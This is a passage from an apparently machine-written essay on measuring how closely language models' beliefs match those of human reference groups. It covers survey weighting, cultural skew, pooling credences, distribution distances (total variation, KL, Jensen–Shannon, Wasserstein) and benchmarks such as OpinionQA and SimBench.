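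Paid annotators are cheap, quick and willing to answer thousands of questions, but they are a convenience sample, made up of whoever is available. One set of human success rates used in AI research comes from 189 residents of the United States and Britain, 64% of them women. Annotators also usually work from written guidelines, so their labels partly reflect those guidelines. Developers often train models on the preferences of similar annotators, which gives a model an advantage when such annotators supply the reference.

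The main argument for using domain experts is that most of the public may have no opinion on technical questions for an AI to match. (Whether experts should take precedence where the public is wrong is a separate question.) For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and, separately, a group of AI experts, whose predictions were far from the public's. Deciding who counts as an expert is difficult. An economist who studies automation and an engineer who builds models could both qualify as AI experts and still expect different things, so the choice of experts largely determines which beliefs the AI is compared with. People who work in a field may also have a financial or reputational stake in its success.

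The last candidate is an idealised informed public, or what ordinary people would believe if they had time to study the evidence. The political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls come closest to measuring this. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them briefing papers and access to competing experts, let them discuss the subject in small groups, and survey them again. The participants remain as diverse as a random sample of the public but become better informed. However, these polls cost far too much to repeat for thousands of questions, and whoever writes the briefing papers has a lot of influence over the result. Almost nobody currently holds the beliefs this method would record, so comparing a model with them couldn't show whether it will surprise its users.

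The intended use often determines whose beliefs should serve as the reference. If more than one choice is still reasonable, researchers should publish a score for each, because the model only has to answer the questions once.

### Weighting and the people who don't answer

Survey samples rarely match the population, so researchers weight the answers. Suppose 70% of respondents have a degree but only 40% of the population does, and 50% of graduates and 30% of non-graduates say yes. The unweighted share of yes answers is 44%. Weighting each education group by its share of the population lowers this to 38%.

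Weighting works if the non-graduates who answered think like those who didn't. It can't correct for people who skip surveys because they distrust institutions, unless distrust is related to age, education or another trait used in the weighting. Weighting also makes the result less precise, because a few people's answers count for many. The smallest state sample in the Public Record survey was 232 people, in Alaska. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 6.4 points, yet Anthropic reports state margins of up to 9.1 points.

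*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which compares the expectations of US adults with those of Anthropic's staff, shows the effect of these choices. A Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes the method. The polling firm Morning Consult collected 10,980 usable responses from US adults in August 2026, using an online panel that people join voluntarily, and weighted them by age, sex, race, education, region and income. The 1,334 staff responses came from an internal poll and were unweighted. Adults who don't use the internet could not take part, and Sacher and colleagues acknowledge that demographic weights may not correct every difference between the panel and the public.

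Voluntary panels also attract people who click at random or lie about themselves to collect a reward. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, found that removing such respondents generally improves the data, but no single method does so reliably. This is a particular problem for a metric of epistemic alignment because random clicking spreads answers evenly over the options, just as a deeply divided or unsure public would.

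Between 12% and 21% of the US adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the analysis left them out. The staff had no such option but could skip a question. On whether AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, 39% of the adults who gave an opinion said yes. If the share of "don't know" answers to that question was in the same range, only 31% to 34% of all the adults asked said yes. Dropping these answers is standard in opinion research, but in a study of belief it discards the survey's clearest evidence of doubt. It would be better to keep "don't know" as a separate answer and to offer it to the models too.

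### Closer to some countries than others

Psychologists use the acronym WEIRD for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, who make up a small part of humanity but most of the participants in psychology experiments. AI research is similarly skewed. Zhou and colleagues cite counts showing that 73% of papers at one leading computing conference from 2016 to 2020, and 84% at another from 2018 to 2022, focused on Western populations.

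Zhou and colleagues then tested whether models lean the same way. Five models, now several generations old, answered World Values Survey questions without being told to represent any country. For each model, the researchers ranked countries by how closely their people's answers matched the model's, then correlated this ranking with rankings of the countries on each of the five WEIRD traits. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.

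All 25 correlations were positive. The strongest were for democracy, from 0.30 for BLOOM and Qwen to 0.42 for GPT-3.5. Those for being Western ranged from 0.11 for BLOOM, whose training data covered 46 languages, to 0.28 for GPT-3.5. The models therefore tended to match WEIRD countries more closely, but the tendency was moderate, and a country's wealth alone was a poor predictor of how well a model matched it.

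Liu, Kaneko and Chu found a similar pattern in an earlier comparison, summarised by Czolgowski and Iyasele. The answers of seven models were closest to those of respondents in the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland, and furthest from those of respondents in Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh. Asking in a country's own language improved the match slightly.

Matching populations that are less Western may have a drawback: Zhou and colleagues conclude that wider cultural representation raises the risk of repeating discriminatory beliefs. They had three models judge which survey answers conflicted with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and found conflicts in 15.6% of BLOOM's answers and 11.9% of GPT-4's. The evidence is weak because it covers only five models, and the pattern is uneven. GPT-3.5 leaned towards Western countries much more than Qwen did, but their conflict rates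 were nearly the same, at 13.9% and 14.0%.

More recent models match public opinion in Asia fairly well on average, but less well on religion. *Mind the Gap: Pitfalls of LLM Alignment with Asian Public Opinion* (Shankar et al., 2026) compared models with weighted national surveys from 12 countries and territories. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, GPT-4o-Mini scored 95.2 on questions that didn't mention religion and 90.2 on those that did. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 94.6 and 89.9. Much of the world's disagreement is about religion, so a benchmark that leaves it out will make models look more representative of people worldwide than they are.

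The language of the questions can also affect how closely a model appears to match people. Interviewers for those Asian surveys used local languages, but the public files give the questions only in English, so Shankar and colleagues paid people to translate them back. For Gemma-3 in Sri Lanka, switching the prompts from English to Sinhala lowered one measure of divergence from 0.47 to 0.32 but barely changed another. A model can therefore appear to differ greatly from Sri Lankans partly because the researchers questioned it in a different language.

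Similar skews in the model and the human sample can also hide each other. A model that answers like an educated Westerner will score well against a panel of educated Westerners. Researchers can find the problem only by collecting answers from people outside that group.

### How the choice reverses a ranking

The choice of reference group can change which model scores as closer to human beliefs. In the Anthropic survey, 91% of staff who responded expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. A model with a credence of 0.70 in that claim would be closer to the staff figure than a model with a credence of 0.50 (a distance of 0.21 compared with 0.41), but further from the public figure (0.31 compared with 0.11). The ranking changes when the reference figure crosses 0.60.

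This comparison mixes shares of survey respondents with models' credences. Someone with a credence of 0.55 and someone with a credence of 0.99 both count as one yes. If yes means a credence above one half and no means one below it, the public's average credence could be anywhere from about 0.20 to 0.70, and the staff's from about 0.46 to 0.96. These ranges overlap, so both groups could have an average of 0.60. The members of the public who said yes would then need an average credence of at least 0.76 and the rest at least 0.34, while the staff who said yes would average only 0.61 to 0.66. That seems unlikely, but the shares alone can't rule it out. A fair test would either ask people for their credences or give the models the original survey question and count their answers.

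Czolgowski and Iyasele's results show a reversal. They used a question about how important God is in people's lives, answered on a scale from 1 to 10. This is closer to a value than to a factual belief, but the problem of choosing a reference is the same. They prompted three models to answer as people of a given country, sex, age group and level of education, 100 times for each of 63 combinations. The table shows the average distance between the models' answers and those of matching survey respondents, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the largest possible distance).

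| Survey respondents | Bielik-11B (Poland) | Gemma3-12B (United States) | Qwen3-4B (China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.173 | 0.199 | 0.436 |
| Slovak | 0.249 | 0.306 | 0.286 |
| American | 0.288 | 0.293 | 0.348 |

Bielik's beliefs are the closest match whichever population is the reference. Gemma is second and Qwen third when the reference is Chinese or American, but their order reverses when it is Slovak. None of the three models is closest to the people it might be expected to resemble, and Qwen is the furthest of the three from the Chinese.

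The Slovak gap between Gemma and Qwen is only 0.02, which may be noise. The exact figures may also be unreliable. Czolgowski and Iyasele write that Gemma answered 7 for nearly every combination, but a model that always answered 7 would be at least 0.47 away from Chinese respondents, whose average answer was 2.8. The distance given for Gemma is 0.199.

Choosing a reference matters even more when developers train on it. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained Bielik further on five American groups' answers to other survey questions, none of them about religion. Bielik's distance from those groups on the God question fell by 17% on average. Its distance from the Slovak groups fell by 10%, but its distance from the Chinese groups rose by 50%. The five groups that Bielik matched worst were all American before the training and all older Chinese people afterwards.

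### Pooling many credences into one

Some metrics compare a model with a single human credence, so researchers have to pool many people's credences into one number that may not match what any of them believes. For example, if two people have credences of 0.99 and 0.50, the plain average is 0.745. The other common rule takes the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The two people's odds are 99 and 1, so the geometric mean is √(99 × 1) ≈ 9.95, which converts back to a probability of 9.95/10.95, or about 0.91.

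The plain average describes the group, since it is the credence you would expect from a member picked at random. The geometric mean of the odds is better suited to combining forecasts, because it gives the same result whether you pool the forecasts before or after everyone updates on the same new evidence. Suppose both people learn something that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Each person's odds double, and so does the geometric mean. The order does matter for the plain average, which gives 0.83 if you update first and 0.85 if you average first.

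The geometric mean handles extreme answers badly. If one person has a credence of exactly 0, the group's credence becomes 0, however large the group is. If one person has a credence of 0 and another has a credence of 1, the group's credence is undefined, as with the 60 people certain of yes and the 40 certain of no. Changing their credences to 0.99 and 0.01 gives a geometric mean of 0.71 and a plain average of 0.60. Survey respondents often say 0% or 100%, so anyone using the geometric mean has to decide how far to move those answers away from the extremes, and that decision can change the result.

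Other rules use a crowd's answers to infer the truth. Prelec and colleagues pick whichever answer is more popular than people predicted. Suppose that 60% of people say Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and that on average people expected 80% to say so. Then 40% said no when people expected only 20%, so the rule picks no, which is correct. The rule can find a better-informed minority without anyone having to identify experts. But it would be an odd reference for epistemic alignment, because in cases like this one it would score a model against a conclusion that most of the crowd rejects.

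For a metric meant to describe a population, the plain average is the safer way to pool human credences. Comparing the model with the full distribution of those credences, without pooling them, is better still.

### A scale for all of humanity

The worldwide reference has no worldwide survey behind it, and one group of researchers has proposed filling the gap with AI. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, argue that claims about "human-level" AI usually depend on whichever people were easy to test. They want to grade test questions by how many people in the whole world could answer them:

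*L* = −log_*B*(*p*)

Here *p* is the share of the world's population that would get the question right, and *B* is the factor by which that share shrinks from one level to the next. If *B* is 10, a question that one person in 100 could answer is at level 2. They estimate that *B* varies from under 2 for language comprehension to about 5 for knowledge and 32 for the length of a task.

Since nobody has tested the whole world, Romero and colleagues have language models estimate *p*. In one example, 19% of pupils correctly answered a question about walking speed from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The researchers describe the pupils, the question and the success rate to the model, then ask it what percentage of the world's population would succeed, taking into account age, health, access to schooling, forgetting and other differences.

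To check the method, they gave models the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or one country's pupils, and asked for the rate in the full sample, which they already knew. On a public reasoning test called ICAR, the models' estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for assuming that the full sample would do as well as the subgroup. On TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, the models mostly did worse than that assumption. Their estimates were off by 12 to 16 points and had a correlation of 0.53 to 0.71 with the true rates, while assuming that everyone would do as well as the one country gave an average error of 13 points and a correlation of 0.83.

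They also did worst where they would be most useful. Romero and colleagues sorted the countries in TIMSS into two clusters. The correlation averaged about 0.59 in the cluster that included the United States, England and Australia, and about 0.02 in the one that included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia. Rich English-speaking countries, where they did better, already have plenty of human data. The researchers see this gap as evidence that the method fails predictably as cultural distance grows, and that better models could close it. None of these checks covers the hardest step, which is generalizing from pupils and volunteers to billions of adults who have never taken such a test.

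The proposal is about success on tests, and beliefs may be harder to estimate. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026), Pew Research Center researchers found that AI stand-ins for survey respondents estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. In a separate chapter, Chapekis and colleagues report that the stand-ins also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look almost universal. A reference built this way would understate the disagreement within each group, which a metric of epistemic alignment is supposed to capture.

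Giving a model more information about each person doesn't seem to help much. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested "digital twins", models that predict one person's answers from that person's earlier ones. According to InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the research, GPT-4.1 received about 128,000 characters of information on each of 1,784 people and predicted their answers to 164 new questions. Its accuracy was 0.748 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.746 when it received only 14 demographic facts and 0.734 when it received no personal information. Random answers scored 0.629, so nearly all of the improvement over guessing came from predicting how people generally answer. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones may do better.

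A model that estimates human beliefs for the reference may also share errors with the model being tested, and better averages wouldn't fix that. Suppose 30% of Egyptians believe a claim, but two models trained on similar text both estimate 60%. If one model's estimate is the reference and the other model answers yes 60 times in 100, the second model gets a perfect score despite being 30 points away from actual Egyptians. Model estimates could still help researchers decide which countries to survey next, but they shouldn't replace surveys in a metric meant to test whether models and people agree.

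### A reference that moves

Human beliefs also change, sometimes quickly. Morning Consult asked another 7,613 US adults the questions from the Anthropic survey in late September 2026, about a month after the first round. The share expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%, according to PyTorchKR. This was the largest change on any question, and larger than chance would normally produce in samples of this size. A model that kept answering 39% would have matched the first round exactly but been off by five points in the second.

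Many comparisons use much older data. The World Values Survey answers in the studies by Zhou and colleagues and by Czolgowski and Iyasele date from 2017 to 2022. A model that matches current public opinion would lose points wherever opinion has changed since then. Researchers should therefore report the date of a metric's human data and repeat the questions whose answers are most likely to have changed.

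The makeup of the reference group can also change. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that in May 2026, 65% of US adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. If 60% of the earlier users believe some claim and 30% of the newcomers do, the share among all users falls from 60% to 54% without anyone changing their mind.

Some of the change may come from the models themselves. In the same poll, 39% of users said they were growing too dependent on language models for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 22% said they had felt manipulated. These self-reports don't show that anyone's beliefs moved towards what a model told them. But if people do form beliefs with a model's help, scoring the model against their beliefs partly compares it with its own earlier output.

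If people adopt the views of a model they consult, its beliefs could appear to match the public's more closely even though the model hasn't changed. Suppose the public's average credence in a claim is 0.40 and the model's is 0.70. The same 65% of people consult the model regularly, and each year they move a tenth of the remaining distance towards its view. After five years, the gap between the public and the model has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.22. The gap is 0.18 among the people who consult the model and still 0.30 among everyone else.

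Surveys that record how much each respondent uses AI could reveal such a pattern, but they couldn't prove what caused it, because people who use AI a lot differ from others in age, education and many other ways. For stronger evidence, researchers could randomly choose half of a sample to discuss a set of questions with a model for a few weeks, then ask everyone for their credences. They would also need to stop participants from pasting the final questions into a chatbot, which is easy to do in an online survey and hard to detect. Older surveys are useful as a record of what people believed before chatbots could have had much influence on them. Most of the World Values Survey answers from 2017 to 2022, for example, predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

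## Comparing answer distributions

To compare people's response distribution with a model's, researchers need a formula that turns the two into one number. Four formulas are in common use, and the choice of formula can change which of two models scores as closer to people.

### The formulas

Let *P*_i be the share of people who choose option *i*, and *Q*_i the share of the model's answers (or the probability it assigns) for the same option. Total variation distance is half the sum of the gaps between them:

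TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ_i |*P*_i − *Q*_i|

This equals the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match people's answers exactly, so it runs from 0 to 1. On a yes-or-no question it is the gap between the two percentages, as in the Philadelphia table.

Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) uses ratios instead of gaps:

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ_i *P*_i ln(*P*_i / *Q*_i)

KL is the average extra penalty for predicting people's answers with the model's percentages instead of the true ones, where the penalty for each answer is −ln *q* and *q* is the probability the forecast gave that answer. It has no upper limit, and it is infinite if the model gives zero probability to an option that anyone chose. Swapping *P* and *Q* changes the result, so researchers have to state the direction.

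Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*):

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence has a maximum of about 0.69 with natural logarithms and 1 with base-2 logarithms. Some researchers report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which turns a divergence of 0.04 into a distance of 0.20. Figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same logarithm base and both report either the divergence or the distance.

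These three formulas ignore the order of the options. Moving answers from "very likely" to "fairly likely" costs as much as moving them to "very unlikely". Wasserstein distance counts how far the answers have to move. For options numbered from 1 to *N*, it is

W(*P*, *Q*) = Σ_k |*F*_P(*k*) − *F*_Q(*k*)|, for *k* from 1 to *N* − 1

where *F*_P(*k*) is the share of people who choose option *k* or an earlier one. If a model gives the same answer every time, W is the average number of steps between that answer and people's answers. The mean distance between a model's credence and each person's credence, which we used for the two groups of 100 people, is the same measure on a continuous scale.

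In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) turned this distance into an alignment score, averaged over all the questions:

alignment = 1 − W(*P*, *Q*) / (*N* − 1)

The largest possible distance is *N* − 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. Santurkar and colleagues leave refusals out of the score and compare them separately. If the last option is noncommittal, such as "about the same", they place it at the average position of the others. Researchers still use the score, for example in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025).

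### One question scored five ways

Suppose a survey asks how likely a new dam is to flood nearby farms, with four options from "very likely" to "very unlikely". The shares of people choosing each option, in that order, are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The table gives scores for four imaginary models, different from those in the Philadelphia example. Model U splits its answers evenly across the options, and the last model always picks "very likely".

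| | Answers to options 1 to 4 | Total variation | Alignment score | KL, people to model | KL, model to people | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.933 | 0.124 | 0.117 | 0.030 |
| Model B | 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.800 | 0.167 | 0.191 | 0.043 |
| Model U | 0.25 each | 0.2 | 0.833 | 0.106 | 0.122 | 0.028 |
| Always option 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.667 | infinite | 0.916 | 0.274 |

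Models A and B both have 20% of their answers in the wrong category. Model A's misplaced answers are one step away, at "fairly likely", and Model B's are three steps away, at "very unlikely". Unlike the alignment score, total variation treats these errors as equal.

Which model ranks first also depends on the formula. Model A does better on the alignment score and on KL from model to people, while Model U does better on KL from people to model and on Jensen–Shannon divergence. A researcher who tried all five formulas and published one could pick the winner, which is a good reason to choose the formula before seeing the results. For a question like this one, I expect most readers to care how far off the model's answers are, which favours Wasserstein distance.

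The last row shows that a score is hard to interpret by itself. A model that would say "very likely" about any dam still gets 0.667, which seems fairly good, but its KL divergence from people's answers is infinite. Researchers often avoid infinities by replacing zeros with a small number, but the result then depends on the number they choose. Replacing each zero with 0.001 gives a divergence of 2.87, while using 0.000001 gives 7.01.

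Model U splits its answers evenly and uses no information about dams or people, yet it beats Model B on every measure except total variation, where they tie. An evenly split model never gets an alignment score below 0.5, even if everybody chooses the same end of the scale. A published score therefore needs an evenly split model's score beside it as a baseline. One way to build this baseline into the score is to divide a model's Wasserstein distance by Model U's and subtract the result from 1. Model U then scores 0, Model A scores 0.6, Model B scores −0.2, and the model that always picks the first option scores −1.

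The right baseline varies by question. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, reports the answers to a survey question about what priority the US government should give to increasing education spending. About 53.8% of people said "a top priority", 34.0% "important, but not a top priority", 8.2% "a lower priority" and 3.9% "should not be done". An even split across the four options would have an alignment score of 0.708, but always choosing the first option would score 0.792, so a model that tends to pick whatever is labelled A would appear to match public opinion well.

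### OpinionQA and the even-split problem

Santurkar and colleagues built the OpinionQA dataset from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in Pew Research Center surveys of US adults. They gave the questions to nine language models and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the option letters with the answers of the public and of 60 demographic groups. All 60 groups were closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change.

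These models are now several generations old, but one result shows a lasting problem with the score. OpenAI's ada, one of the smallest models tested, scored highest of the nine for every income group and political ideology. The much more capable text-davinci-003 had some of the lowest scores and typically put over 99% of its probability on a single option. Ada may have done well partly because its answers were more spread out.

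Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found strong evidence for this explanation. They put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models, shuffled the order of the options and averaged the results. The base models' answers were split almost evenly among the options, whatever the question. Instruction-tuned models varied more, but all the models were closer on average to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 matched people most closely, yet it was closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

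As in the Mongolian example, a model that spreads its answers almost evenly across the options will seem to agree most with whichever group is most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the Pew questions too. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models were closest to people who were poorer, politically moderate, or Protestant or Catholic. Within their categories, these groups' answers were the nearest to an even split. The answers of people over 65 and widowed people, whom the models matched poorly, were the furthest from one. Differences in agreement can therefore depend more on how evenly each group is divided than on the model.

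The census questions are an odd test of a model with no assigned persona, since they ask about things like the respondent's sex and health insurance. The model has neither, so an even split is a reasonable response. But the link between even answers and apparent agreement also held for opinion questions, so it isn't specific to the census.

The alignment score is also a problem for OpinionQA because many of the questions have answer options with no clear order. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) estimates that only about 40% of OpinionQA's answer sets are properly ordered. Counting steps between unordered options makes no sense, so total variation or Jensen–Shannon divergence is a better choice for them. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) chooses its measure by whether the trait is ordered, using Jensen–Shannon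 distance for traits such as gender and Wasserstein distance for age and income.

Changing how models give their answers can also reverse a ranking. Merzlyakova and colleagues tested three small models on 158 questions about gender. Mistral 7B matched people best when it chose from a list or answered freely, but worst when it rated its agreement with each option on a scale. Gemma 12B showed the opposite pattern. Part of the reversal comes from the scoring. The researchers averaged the ratings for each option and rescaled them to sum to 1, which tends to smooth out the distribution.

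### SimBench

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, built the know-nothing baseline into their score. They combined 20 datasets of human answers, covering opinions, moral dilemmas, gambles, personality tests and general knowledge, and tested how well 45 models could predict the distribution of answers in a described group. The score for one question is essentially

*S* = 100 × (1 − TV(*P*, *Q*) / TV(*P*, *U*))

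where *U* is an even split. A perfect prediction scores 100, an even split scores 0, and anything worse is negative. In the actual calculation, Hu and colleagues replace the bottom of the fraction with its average over the whole dataset, because it would be zero whenever people split evenly. On the dam question alone, Models A, B and U would all score 0 by the formula above, since total variation can't tell them apart.

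The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0, which is worse than assuming an even split. Larger models generally did better, but extra reasoning before answering made little difference. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well score higher.

Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They measured human disagreement by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people split evenly. Where people mostly agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of roughly 76 to 24 on a yes-or-no question. On more divided questions, the base models did better. The 60–40 split over Philadelphia is one of these, since its entropy of 0.97 is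 well above 0.8.

They attribute the pattern to two opposing effects. Tuning makes models better at following the instruction to predict a group's answers, which they estimate adds 6.5 points on average. It also concentrates the predictions on one option, which subtracts about 1.7 points. A single average would hide this, so researchers should report results separately for questions with high and low agreement.

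However, the comparison changes both the tuning and how answers were collected. Hu and colleagues read the base models' answers from next-token probabilities, but asked the tuned models to write out percentages. They chose the method that worked best for each type, which is fair for finding the best simulator but doesn't isolate what tuning does to a model's own answers.

### Asking for one answer or for all the percentages

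Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared the two kinds of request in *When Synthetic Users Fail*. They gave four models the demographic profiles of real respondents to the World Values Survey and the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey. They asked for the person's answer in one prompt and the probability of every option in the other. They then added up the results and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the full human distribution.

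On the US survey, the divergence was 0.056 to 0.090 for single answers and 0.011 to 0.023 for probabilities. On the World Values Survey, it was 0.23 to 0.38 for single answers and 0.037 to 0.046 for probabilities. The last range leaves out the smallest model, Llama 8B, because 85% of its answers there were unusable. A likely reason for the difference is that a model asked for one answer gives the most probable one for each profile, so minority answers disappear from the total.

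Chen and colleagues found that models could closely match the overall distribution of answers without predicting individuals' answers any better than a simple table, which looks up the most common answer among people with similar demographics. On the US survey, no model beat the table. On the World Values Survey, all of them were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. The models also greatly exaggerated how much people's politics or country determines their answers.

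The lookup table is a more demanding baseline than an even split, because it uses human data. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) makes a similar comparison, giving each of 37 models a combined score for how well its simulated answers reproduce a survey's statistical properties. The best language model scored 0.81, a standard statistical model fitted to other respondents scored 0.82, and the same people's real answers scored 0.89. Someone who already has survey data may gain nothing by adding a language model.

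### High similarity with large errors

A score can also look good because its formula gives little weight to the errors that matter. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to answer as a group of 20 people who work in security operations centres, and compared the results with a published study of 20 real practitioners. The models seemed close to the humans when measured by one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but a second score, based on chi-square divergence, showed large mismatches for most of them.

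Chi-square divergence squares each gap and divides by the human share:

χ² = Σ_i (*Q*_i − *P*_i)² / *P*_i

The chi-square score that Giarimpampa and colleagues use, 1/(1 + χ²), penalizes errors on rare answers heavily because χ² divides by the human share. Suppose that on a two-option question, 1% of people choose an option and a model gives it 10%. The chi-square score is 0.55, while one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.97 with base-2 logarithms. Giarimpampa and colleagues conclude that the models got the general shape right but gave too much weight to rare options.

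Neither score shows conclusively how close the models were. The chi-square score measures distance, not statistical significance, and it is unstable with only 20 respondents. Each practitioner accounts for 5 percentage points, and χ² is infinite if a model gives any probability to an option that none of them chose. The researchers got a clearer result when they asked models to reproduce annual industry surveys from 2017 to 2025. Even the Jensen–Shannon similarity was low for every model in every year. The models gave nearly the same distributions each time they were asked, so random variation in their output doesn't explain the mismatch.

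### Small samples and statistical tests

Small human samples make models look worse than they are. Suppose a model gives exactly the population's percentages on the dam question. The total variation distance between the model and the survey sample will still average about 0.14 with 20 respondents, 0.07 with 100, and 0.02 with 1,000. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove this error, because distances can't be negative, so the errors never cancel.

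Sampling error distorts comparisons between groups most. If a survey includes 1,000 white respondents and 50 Native American respondents, a model that matches both populations equally well will appear to match Native Americans worse. Researchers can check for this by drawing random samples of 50 white respondents and scoring the model against those.

The same reasoning lets us express a score more intuitively, as a sample size. A total variation distance of 0.2 on the dam question is about what you would get by asking 11 randomly chosen people. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) develops this idea more rigorously, by finding how many simulated answers a researcher can treat as real ones before the confidence intervals become misleading. In *Synthetic social data* (2025), samples of 16 people estimated the population's answers better than the models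 did about 86% of the time, and samples of 128 did so 97.6% of the time. But Model U's score on the dam question is also equivalent to a sample of 11 people, so scores in this unit need a baseline too.

Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, argue that researchers should test statistically for a mismatch instead of judging by eye whether a distance is large. Their main method, a permutation test, pools the human and model answers, shuffles them, and splits them into two groups of the original sizes. Repeating this many times shows how much the groups would differ by chance if all the answers came from the same distribution. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the test rejects the assumption that humans and the model share a distribution.

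They also use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks at the largest gap between the cumulative shares. With *n*₁ human answers and *n*₂ model answers, it finds a mismatch at the 5% level if

max_k |*F*_P(*k*) − *F*_Q(*k*)| > 1.36 × √((*n*₁ + *n*₂) / (*n*₁*n*₂))

On the dam question, the largest gap is 0.2 for each of Models A, B and U. With 100 human and 100 model answers, the threshold is 0.19, so the test rejects all three. With 50 of each, the threshold rises to 0.27 and the test rejects none, even though the models are the same.

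Hong and colleagues applied both tests to GPT-3.5-Turbo on 498 contentious OpinionQA questions, prompting it to answer as a member of various demographic groups. The permutation test found a mismatch on at least 75% of the questions for every group, whereas a perfect model would show one on about 5% by chance. Mismatches were most common on the questions that divided people most, which fits the SimBench results for tuned models.

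A test of this kind can show that two distributions differ, but not that the difference matters. With 10,000 answers on each side, a gap of two percentage points is statistically significant. Finding no significant difference is also weak evidence of a match, because a small survey can miss a large difference. To show that a model is close, researchers need an equivalence test, as *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes. They state the largest gap they would accept, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. For a yes-or-no question where opinion is split nearly evenly, ruling out a gap of more than five points takes at least 270 respondents, even if the sample and the model agree exactly. Many demographic groups in published comparisons are smaller than that.

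### What opinion surveys show about factual belief

Most of the data behind these scores come from opinion surveys, which mix questions of fact with questions of value, such as whether education spending should be a top priority. Santurkar and colleagues state that their questions have no correct answers. Some questions are about the respondent's own circumstances. For example, Hong and colleagues used one about how safe the local community is from crime.

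Epistemic alignment concerns questions about the world everyone shares, such as whether crime has risen nationally. Surveys include some of these questions, but averaging over all questions hides the results on them. With little effort, researchers could label which questions in existing datasets are of this kind and publish separate scores for them.

SimBench comes closer than OpinionQA to measuring factual belief, because some of its datasets ask people to choose the correct answer to a factual question. It also includes a dataset on conspiracy beliefs, where even the best models did very poorly, often worse than if they had predicted an even split across the answers. Hu and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models less likely to reproduce such views. The tuned models were predicting other people's answers, so their low scores show that they misjudged how many people hold these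 beliefs, but not what they would say if asked about the conspiracies directly.

Even a factual survey question doesn't always reveal what people believe. Santurkar and colleagues note that answers depend on wording, and that some respondents give the answer they think sounds acceptable. People may also use a factual question to express support for a political party. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether a model's multiple-choice answers reflect what it says in conversation.

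A survey designed for epistemic alignment would ask each person for their credence in each of a set of checkable claims, and ask the model the same questions in many separate conversations. Wasserstein distance suits these data because it treats a credence of 0.6 as closer to 0.7 than to 0.1. It can also distinguish a group of unsure people from a group of confident people who disagree, even if both groups have the same average credence.

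## Comparing doubts and mistakes

The distance between people's and a model's answer distributions depends on which answers each favours and how spread out each distribution is. Researchers can also measure doubt separately, by checking whether the model is unsure about the same questions as people. Or they can compare only mistakes, by checking whether people and the model get the same questions wrong.

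### Ranking questions by doubt

Entropy is a common measure of how divided a set of answers is:

H = −Σ_i *p*_i log₂ *p*_i

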